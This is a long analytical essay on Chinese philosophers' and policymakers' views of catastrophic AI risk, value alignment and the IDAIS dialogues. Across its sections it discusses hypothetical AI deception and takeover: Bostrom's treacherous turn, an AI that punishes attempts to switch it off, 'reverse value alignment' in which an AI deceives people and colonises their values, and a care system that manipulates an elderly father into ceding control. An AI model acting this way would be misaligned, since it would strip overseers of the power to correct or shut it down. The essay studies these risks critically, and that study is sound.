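People may find a risk less alarming because they think it is less likely or because they think the outcome would be less bad. Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that machines will replace humanity. One puts the loss at 100, while the other puts it at 40 because the machines would be companions worth having in the world. Their expected losses are 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the second person is calmer despite making the same forecast. A third person, who doubts that machines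 will ever surpass people, puts the chance at 0.1% and has an expected loss of 0.1 even if they also put the loss at 100.

Non-anthropocentrism can make someone like the second person, but it does not directly change the probability that a machine escapes control. That depends on what the machine can do and what it pursues, not on how highly its makers rank themselves. The usual comparison is with a builder who pours concrete over an ants' nest without hating ants. A builder who believes that all living things are equal may do the same.

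The humbler view may not make the outcome less bad either. A machine that took over the Earth's land and energy would destroy forests and animals along with people, and someone who values those beings for their own sake should count their loss too. The loss is smaller only if the remaining machines have value of their own. A superintelligence that makes paperclips and feels nothing would be a poor companion, so the view gives no reason to worry less about the case that worries Bostrom most.

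Song also admits that AI is not a natural development. She writes that, from the viewpoint of unity between humans and nature, people should guide AI and sometimes suppress it. This doctrine can therefore support a ban on AI as easily as a relaxed attitude toward it.

Acceptance of change has a more serious problem, because an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. Wilhelm said that there was no situation without a way out, but an existential catastrophe would be one. Acceptance is good advice in most crises because people who survive can adapt and try again.

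Self-correction is the most promising of Song's reasons because it could lower the probability of catastrophe. Developers who cared less about wealth and winning would be less likely to race. But it depends on all developers behaving well, which Yudkowsky saw as a weakness in any plan, and Song wrote that human-centred thinking was still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China.

### How strong is the evidence for a cultural difference?

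The explanation depends on there being less alarm in China, but Song cites no survey of scholars or the public to show this. Big Think's excerpt mentions "some studies" in which China scores high on acceptance of robots and low on fear of AI, but does not identify them. Even if those findings are right, they don't settle whether there is less alarm about catastrophic risk, because someone can enjoy using a robot waiter and still expect superintelligence to lead to catastrophe.

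A better survey would ask separately how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and would also compare people within China. If the traditions cause the calm, practising Buddhists and committed Confucians should be calmer than other Chinese people with similar jobs and schooling but little interest in either tradition. Without such a comparison, a gap between China and the West could equally reflect economic growth, press coverage or trust in the government.

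Chinese philosophers' own explanations for their lack of fear are better evidence, and they mostly suggest that the philosophers did not believe in the danger. Yuan relied on Marx's idea of practice and Searle's Chinese room, Li Shuai on the lack of emotions in machines, and Xu on the gap between real AI and films. None of these arguments depends on Daoist or Buddhist ideas, and British and American sceptics often made the same ones.

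The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If the calm comes from disbelief, it should fade as machines improve, but it should survive if it comes from a humbler view of humans. Yang began to write about the catastrophic risks of superintelligence after language models had become impressive, which fits disbelief better, though this is evidence from only one philosopher.

Song acknowledges that some philosophers are alarmed, which is compatible with her claim about what is typical. She reports that Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten family duties. Zhao is harder to reconcile with her claim. He knows the traditions thoroughly, uses their ideas throughout, and concludes that people may not gamble with human existence. He takes his rule against dangerous inventions from the *Book of Changes*, in which Song finds a reason to be at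 ease with change. If the same text can support both attitudes, it can't by itself explain why a reader adopts one of them.

### One Chinese tradition or several?

Critics object that this kind of explanation makes Chinese thought seem too uniform. *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, describes early Chinese attitudes to technology that "range widely" and resemble European worries at the start of the Industrial Revolution. In the Warring States period, more than 2,200 years ago, stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds were already making people anxious about uncontrollable destruction.

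One of the best-known Chinese stories about a machine comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. A disciple of Confucius meets an old gardener carrying water from a well in a jar, and tells him about a device that could water a hundred plots a day. The gardener already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it. He says that clever machines lead to clever schemes, and that a scheming mind loses its simplicity. Li Chenyang disagrees with the gardener, but the story shows that a Daoist can object to a machine that works perfectly and threatens nobody's life.

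Other schools disagreed with the gardener. The Mohists, described in Big Think's excerpt as siding with artisans, argued against the Confucian ideal of transmitting old knowledge rather than creating anything new. In the eleventh century Shen Kuo, who wrote on physics, mathematics and medicine, saw no conflict between technology and the teachings of Confucius. According to the excerpt, Song finds support for a relaxed view of AI in schools whose early members often condemned machines.

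Even the description of Confucianism as non-anthropocentric is questionable. Xunzi called humans the most precious beings under heaven because they have a sense of what is right and can form communities. According to the *Analects*, when a stable burned down, Confucius asked whether anyone was hurt and did not ask about the horses. Later Confucians such as Zhang Zai, who wrote in the eleventh century that all things are his companions, fit Song's account much better.

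Official documents are just as mixed. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness", which Di Toro connects to Confucian thought. She also contrasts the Foreign Ministry's 2022 position paper, which never asserts human primacy, with European guidelines that give humans a "moral status of primacy". But the position paper describes its approach as "people-centered", and the 2021 norms make humans ultimately responsible for what AI does, so Chinese officials probably do not regard machines as equal companions.

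Big Think's excerpt adds the political objection that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. Such claims therefore need careful checking, though they may still be true. Not all modern uses of the traditions favour AI. D'Ambrosio's *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* draws on Daoism to criticise promises of prediction and control through AI.

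The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, which covers a 2020 workshop held with Cambridge, offers an answer to the general charge. It acknowledges 150 years of imported ideas but holds that older "sticky" cultural components still shape how people in China see AI. That is plausible, but people may quote Confucius at a conference without relying on him when they estimate a risk. Song's essay also makes a more modest claim, that the traditions help explain why *some* Chinese philosophers are less alarmed. The critics' examples do not refute that claim, but they weaken her broader contrast between a calm East and a panicking West.

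By 2025 Song was putting more weight on how people should treat machines. In *Ideas for a Changing World*, a lecture at the University of Tokyo, Song (2025) listed existential risk among the disruptions AI may bring and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on machines that might manipulate people. She then classed AI systems as *wu* (物), a word that covers creatures, objects and things people make. Following the Confucian scholar Yao Zhongqiu, she extended Zhang Zai's idea of companionship to them. One slide includes the question "Will humans love us back?" and refers to hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia in 2015.

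Hinton warns that machines may harm people, which is the opposite of what happened to hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed. Kindness to robots may make us better people, and it would matter a great deal if they could suffer. But kindness would protect us from a superintelligence only if the machine cared how we had behaved, which is one of the things its designers would have to get right.

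### Zeng Yi on symbiosis

Zeng Yi uses the same traditions as Song but is much more worried. Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, wrote the Chinese edition's chapter on a harmonious society of humans and AI. At the March 2018 workshop he had already imagined future machines with their own interests, emotions and dreams, and asked what attitude people would need to live alongside them.

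In the lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng contrasts preventing risks, which he calls passive, with his goal of "optimizing symbiosis", which he calls active. He proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, should resemble the Confucian exemplary person, the Daoist "true person" or a Buddha. He also borrows from *ubuntu*, an African philosophy in which a person exists through others, so his ideal is less exclusively Chinese than Song's. He associates the picture of AI as a competitor or enemy with "most countries in Western society", which overlooks Chinese writers such as Jiang Xiaoyuan, who compared AI to a growing tiger.

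Zeng warns that an AI able to evolve by itself might change its goal, exploit human weaknesses, or deceive and destroy people without their noticing. He therefore keeps "red lines" that nobody may cross and insists that people must not give up meaningful control. But he also thinks that alignment with human values is not enough, because human values will have to adapt to a society shared with AI, and people change more slowly than machines. These positions are in tension. A machine under human control is not an equal partner, and if human values must adapt to the machine, it becomes hard to say at what point people have given up control.

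What would make a much stronger partner keep to the arrangement? Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, two philosophers at Xiamen University, argue from evolution and game theory, without the three traditions, that humans and AI could live together in harmony. In game theory, the usual case for cooperation depends on repeated dealings. Take the payoffs from the earlier arms race between two states: 4 for exploiting the other side, 3 for cooperating and 1 for open conflict. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a player values the next round compared with this one. If cheating leads to conflict ever after, cooperation pays when:

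δ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

Most players who expect to meet again will pass that test. Now suppose one player is so strong that it still gets 3.5 from open conflict. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 3.5) = 2, which is impossible. A symbiosis based on mutual advantage therefore lasts only while each side needs the other or can be hurt by it, and a superintelligence might eventually neither need humans nor be vulnerable to them.

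Zeng responds to existential risk by proposing a machine that cares about people even when it has nothing to gain from them. He is inspired by Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil and must act on it. In the research programme he bases on this, a machine would first perceive itself, then distinguish itself from others, then understand and share their feelings, and finally become altruistic and develop moral intuition. His team has worked on robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, and on a model that reproduces the rubber hand illusion, in which a person starts to feel that a fake hand is their own.

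These experiments cover the easier parts of the programme. A robot can recognise its reflection without caring about anyone, and people who share others' feelings can still be cruel to them. Zeng's programme would also give machines the self-awareness that Zhao most feared. Developers would need a way to tell a kind machine from one that had only learned to act kindly.

In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), excerpts from an interview in which Zeng argued for going slowly. He described general AI as a tool but superintelligence as something like a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people might not understand. We don't know whether it would turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Even if it were not malevolent, its abilities could magnify a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He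 therefore wanted developers to build in safety from the start and not reduce it to improve performance.

Zeng's argument for delay requires only that an irreversible mistake is possible and that extra time might help to avoid it. His remarks about consciousness are not essential to it. Getting everyone to slow down is harder than making the case for delay. Zeng observed that one country might create superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everybody would take global cooperation, and he called for an effective international institution to coordinate it.

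Zeng also expected the main current method of teaching AI systems human values, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail for superintelligence. In this method, people judge a system's answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Zeng wanted machines to develop morality of their own, instead of only obeying values that people impose on them.

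## The debate on value alignment after ChatGPT

Others shared Zeng's doubt that engineers could simply teach machines human values. Philosophers in China took up alignment mainly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Engineers had taken it up earlier, and some of them had read Bostrom.

### A much-quoted sentence from Peking University

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts in the two countries. Its first Chinese example comes from computer scientists at Peking University, who wrote that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The quotation is from the paper that proposed assessing advanced AI by its ability, motive and behaviour, which went online in June 2021, almost 18 months before ChatGPT, with the English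 title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Wasil and Durgin's reference list gives only the lead author's given name, "Yuqing". The full name is Liu Yuqing, and the co-authors were Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen.

The sentence appears in the paper's conclusion without a citation, but it almost certainly comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Liu and colleagues cite the book repeatedly elsewhere, including for the "treacherous turn", in which a machine obeys while it is weak and rebels once it is strong. Bostrom opens his chapter on controlling a superintelligence by supposing that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. He then asks whether people could engineer a "controlled detonation" that produces the result they want, or at least an acceptable one. Liu and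 colleagues likewise go on to call for a controlled intelligence explosion, with initial conditions that lead to a result people want or can at least accept.

Bostrom's supposition became a flat assertion in Chinese, and his "existential catastrophe" became a "definite catastrophe" (*quedingxing zainan* 确定性灾难), which no longer refers to humanity's whole future. Wasil and Durgin present the sentence as a sign that Chinese and American experts understand the dangers in the same way. But repeating an argument one has read is weaker evidence of agreement than reaching it independently. Wasil and Durgin also say that they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Liu and colleagues themselves complained that Chinese universities and companies paid little attention to the safety of general AI.

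The paper follows Bostrom closely, but it keeps the argument from consciousness. In its version of the treacherous turn, AI has both surpassed people and become conscious like them, whereas Bostrom does not require consciousness.

### Can anyone state human values?

Liu and colleagues had already run into the problem that philosophers later took up. A table with the right response to every situation would be infinitely long, so engineers need general rules. Liu and colleagues suggested generating rules at random and keeping those that score best, but whoever writes the scoring function must already know what people value.

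Xia Yonghong, a philosopher of cognitive science at Beijing Normal University, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. In *人工智能伦理治理范式* ("The paradigm of ethical governance of AI"), Xia (2025) draws on the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that much of human common sense is skill rather than a set of facts. Most people know how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, though no manual specifies the distance. A good carer adjusts how they lift a patient in response to small signs of discomfort.

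Even a machine with all the right knowledge would have to work out which parts of it matter at a given moment. Xia illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots, each sent into a room to fetch a battery that is on the same trolley as a time bomb.

1. The first robot pulls out the trolley, and the bomb comes with it.
2. Its designers teach the second robot to work out the consequences of its actions. It is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether the colour of the room will change, when the bomb goes off.
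3. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still sorting them when the bomb goes off.

Language models have weakened this objection by learning a great deal of common sense from examples rather than explicit rules, and most would now notice the bomb. Lifting a frail patient is still a better example for Xia, because text conveys little of a carer's physical skill.

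Xia concludes that present systems fail at alignment because they are not intelligent enough. A normal person who asks for water also means "but don't flood the house", and a machine that misses the second part has misunderstood. He mistakenly includes Bostrom's paperclip machine among his examples. That machine may understand that its makers don't want to become paperclips and carry on anyway, because its goal is to make paperclips. Xia does discuss superintelligences that understand people and ignore them, but he supposes that they have developed values of their own.

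Others look for a smaller or better-defined target. In *人工智能体价值对齐的分布式路径探赜* ("A distributed path to value alignment for AI agents"), Yan Kunru (2024) of South China Normal University proposes basic moral principles and ethical bottom lines. Listing a few things a machine must never do is easier than describing everything people care about, but a capable machine may cause a harm that isn't on the list.

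*“价值对齐”还是“理由对齐”?* (2025) ("Value alignment or reason alignment?") proposes aligning machines with people's reasons rather than their values. Suppose a machine has promised to keep a patient's diagnosis secret, and telling one relative would make everyone slightly happier. If the right act is whatever produces the most value, the machine should tell the relative. If reasons come first, the promise is a reason to stay silent, and a little extra happiness may not outweigh it. This is a better account of duties, but it doesn't show how to make a machine that can state good reasons act on them.

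### Whose values?

In June 2023 the psychologist Liu Chao wrote that discussion of value alignment was "in full swing". The title of his newspaper manuscript, *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”* (2023), suggests the problem with the phrase "human values", since people disagree about them. Xia adds that values change over time, and that a single standard would probably favour the values of white, middle-class Western men. He also fears that such a standard would give more power to whoever operates the AI.

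Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, went further in an essay translated as *value alignment is a pseudo concept*. He begins with the May 2024 resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, and argues that humanity is not a single subject, so AI can't be aligned with it. Wang's essay shows that this complaint also comes from within the industry, not only from its critics.

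Disagreement over values does little to weaken the argument for catastrophic risk. Buddhists, liberals and Marxists disagree about how to live, but nearly all of them would object to a machine that killed everyone. If engineers can't make a machine respect even that shared preference, they have a problem before they need to choose between moral traditions. The disagreement matters more once they can control the machine, because someone then has to decide what it is for.

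Shen Xiangping of Renmin University looks for an answer in the "common values of all humanity" (*quan renlei gongtong jiazhi* 全人类共同价值), which he interprets as a rationality of survival that starts from the need to live together. In *价值对齐与人类价值共识及其生存理性* ("Value alignment, human value consensus and its rationality of survival"), Shen (2024) adds that people facing uncertainty need both efficient intelligence and the wisdom to achieve good ends. Xi Jinping used the phrase "common values of all humanity" at the United Nations in 2015 to refer to peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Governments can all endorse these values while disagreeing about what democracy requires, so someone would still have to interpret them for a machine.

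Gan and Peng (2026), in *人工智能价值对齐的目标* ("The target of AI value alignment"), think one principle can replace the list. They call it natural justice and define it as a strategy for repeated games:

- Cooperate in the first round.
- After that, reward or punish others according to what they did.
- If you cheated in the last round, make amends.

They treat similar games as rounds of one endless game, so cheating one partner can bring punishment from another. This is much more precise than "common values", and most cultures value some form of reciprocity. But a reciprocal machine is not always safe. If it counted an attempt to switch it off as cheating, the rule would require it to punish the people responsible.

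Xu Yingjin, who had earlier blamed films for the fear of AI, wants to preserve disagreement. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge of the alignment problem for DeepSeek"), he argues that a well-aligned system should keep the harmless preconceptions that make cultures different and filter out harmful prejudices. He defines a prejudice as a preconception that someone keeps despite striking counterexamples. Expecting chopsticks at dinner is harmless, but someone who has met several excellent women mathematicians and still thinks women can't do mathematics is prejudiced.

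The test works for beliefs about facts. It is less useful for disagreements about what is good, such as whether grown children should live with their parents, because it is unclear what would count as a counterexample.

### Wu Jing on general AI and capital

Wu Jing, a philosopher at Nanjing Normal University, asks what happens to human knowledge when everyone gets it from the same few AI models. In *通用人工智能會預設一種“公理化”的普遍性嗎?* ("Does general AI presuppose an 'axiomatic' universality?"), Wu (2023) combines research on language models with the work of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze.

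Deleuze thought that older societies controlled people through "codes", rules tied to particular places and meanings, such as a custom about who may farm a field. Capitalism works through "axioms", which apply to anything and need no explanation. For example, people can put a price on rice, labour or a song without understanding any of them. Wu argues that a large language model treats knowledge in a similar way. It turns every kind of speech into data on a common scale and calculates what is likely to come next. The system can take in more and more material, while its central method stays closed to the public.

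Wu supports this with two findings. In one study, people with and without technical training trusted an AI's output too readily when it came as numbers. In another, researchers trained language models on text that earlier models had written, and the unusual parts of the original data gradually disappeared, an effect known as model collapse.

We can see why with a simple case. Suppose that one text in 1,000 mentions a local custom, and that a model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the custom is:

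0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the successor can't learn about the custom from those texts, and neither can any later model. Common customs are unlikely to be lost this way. Wu fears that this process will make knowledge more uniform while people take it for a neutral picture of the world.

Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original human texts in the training data. Collapse is also not specific to capitalism, since a state laboratory that trained models only on their own output would lose the same rare customs. Wu's argument about capital is stronger as an account of who chooses the data and who profits from the result.

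Wu doesn't discuss extinction or whether people could stop a superintelligence, so the paper addresses a different question instead of answering the argument about catastrophic risk. Loss of control and the narrowing of human thought are largely independent problems. A perfectly obedient AI could still make human thought more uniform, and people could still lose control of an AI that preserved every local custom in its training data. But Wu does give a reason for caution about learning human values from text, since the values learned from text may be mostly those of people who write a lot online.

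### Confucian targets and what makes people human

Yan Hongxiu and Li Yang work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, like Jiang Xiaoyuan, but are less hostile to AI than he was. In *价值对齐是人类通往未来的“必经之路”吗?* ("Is value alignment 'the only road' to the future for humanity?"), Yan and Li (2024) answer yes, provided that the baseline for alignment is the protection of what makes people human. They warn that if technology becomes the baseline, alignment may fall into "techno-catastrophism".

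A machine can fail to meet this baseline even if it does everything its users ask, because people who rely on it may lose the ability to make up their own minds. The difficulty is agreeing on what makes people human. Li Chenyang, for example, thought there was no human essence to lose, while Confucians who define people by their relationships would worry most about families.

Confucian writers can readily propose *ren* (仁), benevolence or humaneness, as the target of alignment. Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan, contrasts it with mere cleverness (*zhi* 智) and wants people to use cleverness in the service of *ren*. But Chen argues that AI can't understand *ren* because it has no body and feels no pain. On this view, *ren* can guide the people who build and use AI, but engineers can't put it into the machine. Li's Mencian machine and Zeng's altruistic robots are more ambitious proposals,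 since both would make the machine itself moral.

In the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, Wang Qian (2026) likewise turns to Chinese tradition for principles of AI development, such as letting the Dao guide technique, putting people first and matching happiness to virtue. These are aims for a whole society, and an engineer would still need to know what a particular machine should do when two of the aims conflict.

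Role ethics could be more specific. Roger Ames, who wrote a chapter in the Berggruen book, reads Confucianism as an ethics of roles, in which people's duties to each other depend on whether they are parent and child, teacher and pupil, or ruler and minister. A machine could serve as a nurse in one house and a tutor in another, with different duties in each.

The minister is the most interesting role for a machine more capable than the people it serves. When a disciple asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler but to oppose him openly. A machine that did this would be honest about its disagreements and leave the decision to people, which is much of what safety researchers want. But Mencius held that a tyrant loses his claim to be a king, and he defended the overthrow of one. A superintelligent minister might decide that its ruler had become a tyrant, so giving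 a machine this role doesn't remove the need to control how it interprets the role.

### Alignment in both directions

Several authors object that alignment is one-sided because it requires machines to adapt but not people. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), for instance, rejects the division between human subject and machine object, and suggests that technocratic control could bring the singularity closer.

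Xia offers a detailed alternative called "value symbiosis". He thinks machines will master common sense only if they have fragile bodies and needs of their own. Such machines would develop their own values, which might be hostile to people, so he proposes two principles. The first is mutual benefit, which means each side should gain from the other's existence. For example, machines might live in deserts and do dangerous work, while people live on sunny plains, write poetry and produce the electricity that machines need. The second is mutual recognition. Each side should respect the other's purposes for their own sake, since people have often fought over religion and status as well as resources.

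Xia takes existential risk seriously, and his first principle at least identifies a motive for peace. But he also says that people must not let a superintelligence control the production of every resource or become more general in its abilities than they are. A system no more general than people would hardly be a superintelligence. Xia acknowledges a wider problem, which he calls an "innovation-risk spiral", in which engineers need more autonomous AI to solve today's alignment problem, but that AI creates a worse one.

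AI's influence on human values may already be a danger. Sun and Wang (2026), in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* ("Rebuilding the AI governance paradigm facing reverse value alignment"), call this influence "reverse value alignment" and divide it into three stages: the AI deceives people about its values, people hand over their authority, and the AI then colonises human values. This usefully describes how people could lose control without a war. Sun and Wang respond by treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance. It is unclear why this would stop the process, because people may hand over authority more readily to something they regard as an equal.

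#### Wang and Ma's society of many intelligences

Wang and Ma, the two Xiamen philosophers who hope for harmony between humans and AI, begin by claiming that general AI is impossible in principle but superintelligence is possible. They imagine a plague that spares dogs, so that people survive by transplanting their brains into dogs' bodies. The usual ways of telling people from dogs would then fail. They argue that we likewise have no firm way to tell general AI from human intelligence, so the question of whether general AI is possible has no cognitive meaning. But they think a superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from human intelligence, just as we can recognise a bald man without knowing exactly how few hairs make someone bald.

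The example of baldness counts against their argument. No sharp line separates bald men from others, yet many men are borderline cases. A vague boundary between human and machine intelligence likewise doesn't prevent a machine from reaching it. The vagueness would also matter little to Bostrom's argument, which depends on a machine that can outplan people, whatever the earlier stages are called.

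They then distinguish two kinds of society. In a "single-intelligence" society, each new intelligence destroys and replaces the old one. They call this a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a "multiple-intelligence" society, several kinds of intelligence live together and play a positive-sum game, in which total gains exceed total losses. They list nine possible members, including genetically enhanced humans, swarms of machines and beings that exist only in virtual worlds.

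Wang and Ma want people to move to the second kind of society before superintelligence arrives. But a positive sum can still leave one side worse off. Suppose humans and machines each start with 50 units of resources, and humans end up with 10 while machines end up with 190. The total has doubled, but humans have lost four-fifths of what they had.

Wang and Ma also need to show that coexistence would last. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is stable if newcomers who behave differently do worse than those who follow it. To apply this test, we would have to know what a superintelligence would gain and lose by turning against people. Wang and Ma give no payoffs and build no model, so they show only that a peaceful society is conceivable.

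They also propose recognising AI as a moral subject. They rely on John Searle's theory that people create social positions by declaring them, as when a community makes someone its president, and argue that a self-aware AI could declare its own moral status. But Searle's theory also requires collective acceptance, so an AI could not gain moral status just by declaring it, any more than a man could become president by declaring himself one.

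Wang and Ma, unlike Wu, try to answer the catastrophic argument. They accept that a superintelligence could enslave or exterminate people, and warn that now may be the last good time to act. Besides laws and ethics committees, they recommend giving machines compassion as early as possible, which they think would probably prevent both outcomes. But making a machine compassionate is itself an alignment problem, and probably a harder one than making it obey, so their harmonious society, which was meant to replace alignment, still depends on it.

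### Chen Yun between acceleration and superalignment

In *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital governance in the AI era"), submitted in June 2025, Chen Yun (2026) contrasts two Silicon Valley movements, effective accelerationism and superalignment. Effective accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose regulation. In Chen's account, they see AI as the next step in evolution and can accept that it may replace humanity. Supporters of superalignment want to solve alignment before AI becomes too powerful, even if this slows progress. Yang Qingfeng also discusses superalignment, as one of several scientific responses to catastrophic risk.

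Chen interprets the conflict through the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, which concerns the most efficient way to reach a goal, and value rationality, which concerns whether the goal is worth reaching. Chen associates the accelerationists with the first and the superalignment camp with the second, and thinks a good society needs both. The main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. But the board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with it, so the dispute may have been less philosophical than Chen suggests.

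The contrast is also too simple. Superalignment is a research programme, and a company can pursue it while racing to build stronger models, as OpenAI did. Chen treats it as a political movement for regulation as well, which overlooks people who support the research but oppose regulation.

Chen wants to get beyond both technological utopia and prophecies of doom, but the paper is more critical of the utopian side. It calls accelerationism a form of social Darwinism and superalignment a form of humanism. Chen says that doomsday warnings are less frightening than indifference to them, and cites the Club of Rome, which warned in 1972 that unlimited growth could lead to collapse. Chen thinks people prevented the collapse by listening to the warning. It is too early to know whether they did, since by Chen's own account the warning covered the whole first half of the 21st century.

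As a remedy, Chen proposes a short humanist manifesto. It calls for AI that stays silent at times such as mourning, education that includes touching soil as well as programming, and cities that leave room for chance meetings. Its fourth article draws a "middle way" (*zhongyong* 中庸) boundary between people and machines, under which people should pursue excellence in AI as a tool, be cautious about letting it make decisions, and guard the boundary strictly where values are concerned. Chen also calls for a global commission to regulate AI.

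These proposals address the loss of human judgment better than the loss of control. Chen accepts that AI might improve itself within hours and escape human restraint, but reading difficult books and getting to know one's neighbours wouldn't stop such a system. Only the commission and the limits on machine decisions address that danger directly, and Chen doesn't explain how anyone would enforce them on a superintelligence. Chen takes the catastrophic argument seriously, but most of the paper is about how to live well with AI.

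### One instruction under three standards

The same behaviour can count as aligned by one standard in this debate and misaligned by another. Suppose a man tells the AI system that runs his elderly father's home, "Make sure Dad takes his blood pressure pills every day." The standard could be the son's intended goal, shared social values, or a process of mutual adaptation in which the family and the system both change.

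| What the system does | Intended goal | Shared social values | Mutual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps giving the pills after the doctor stops them | Failure: the son wanted his father to be healthy | Failure: it harms a patient | Failure: the system did not adjust |
| It hides the pills in the father's porridge, as the son secretly hoped it would | Success | Failure if an adult must consent; disputed if families may decide | Failure: the father had no say |
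| Over a year, it persuades the father to leave every decision to it, and the whole family is happy | Success: he takes his pills | Disputed: he is content but has lost his independence | Apparent success: everyone has adapted |

The first case is the one Xia has in mind when he says that machines are not intelligent enough, and it fails all three standards. The second shows why the son's intention is too narrow a target, and why an appeal to social values raises the question of whose values. Under mutual adaptation, the system would ask why the father skips his pills. It might find that they make him dizzy, and the family might then ask the doctor for another drug. This is the best response, and it supports the argument that alignment should be mutual.

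In the third case, however, mutual adaptation gives the wrong answer or none. The machine has changed the people who are supposed to judge it, so their approval is no longer good evidence that it is aligned. Sun and Wang would call this reverse alignment, and Yan and Li would say that the system has failed to protect what makes the father human. But both judgments use a standard that the machine is not allowed to change.

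The same problem is much more serious with a superintelligence. If it took control of the world and persuaded people to welcome this, the outcome would count as a success by a standard based only on mutual adaptation. Those who want humans and machines to adapt to each other therefore need to say what people must never give up, such as the power to correct the machine or switch it off.

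## Dialogues, institutes and policy papers on extreme AI risk

Chinese scientists and officials also came to insist that people must remain able to correct an AI system or switch it off. Between 2019 and 2026 they wrote this demand into principles, joint statements and official frameworks. They often borrowed from the argument that philosophers in China were debating, but the philosophers took little part in the drafting.

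### From the Beijing AI Principles to the Security Council

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles together with universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. Zeng Yi led the drafting. Most of the fifteen principles concern ordinary matters such as privacy and fairness. One warns against a "malicious AI race" and recommends "optimizing symbiosis", an ideal Zeng also promotes in his lectures. The last encourages continuing research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence, though this early Chinese policy text does not mention extinction.

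Two years later an advisory body to the science ministry published the ethical norms that made humans ultimately responsible for AI. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the body. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, treat the norms as the first significant sign of concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese policy, because they include a call to keep AI "always under human control". That reading may be generous, since the phrase could also apply to ordinary safety concerns, such as control of a driverless bus.

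Zeng was much more explicit when he briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023. He said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". The second claim is close to the orthogonality thesis, because it assumes that a machine won't start to care about people just by becoming more intelligent.

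At the same meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both men were worried about control, but Zhang talked about risks "beyond human control" while the scientist talked about extinction. Both quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the current name of Yudkowsky's organisation. MIRI collected the statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so they are not representative of what Chinese officials usually say about AI.

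Zeng had already signed two open letters that year. The first, in March, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems. The second, which the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published in May, was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed the second letter too. Signatories could agree with that sentence for many different reasons, so their signatures don't show that they accepted Bostrom's.

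### Five dialogues among scientists

On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI summit opened at Bletchley Park, Chinese and Western scientists released a joint statement. They had met earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places the meeting at Bletchley. Only four of the 19 signatories worked in China. The Chinese government separately signed the summit's own Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

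The Ditchley meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Russell and Yoshua Bengio convened it with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) and Zhang Ya-Qin, two scientists from Tsinghua. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. There had been five dialogues by spring 2026.

| Place | Date | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | October 2023 | AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" |
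| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use could have "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Some systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" |
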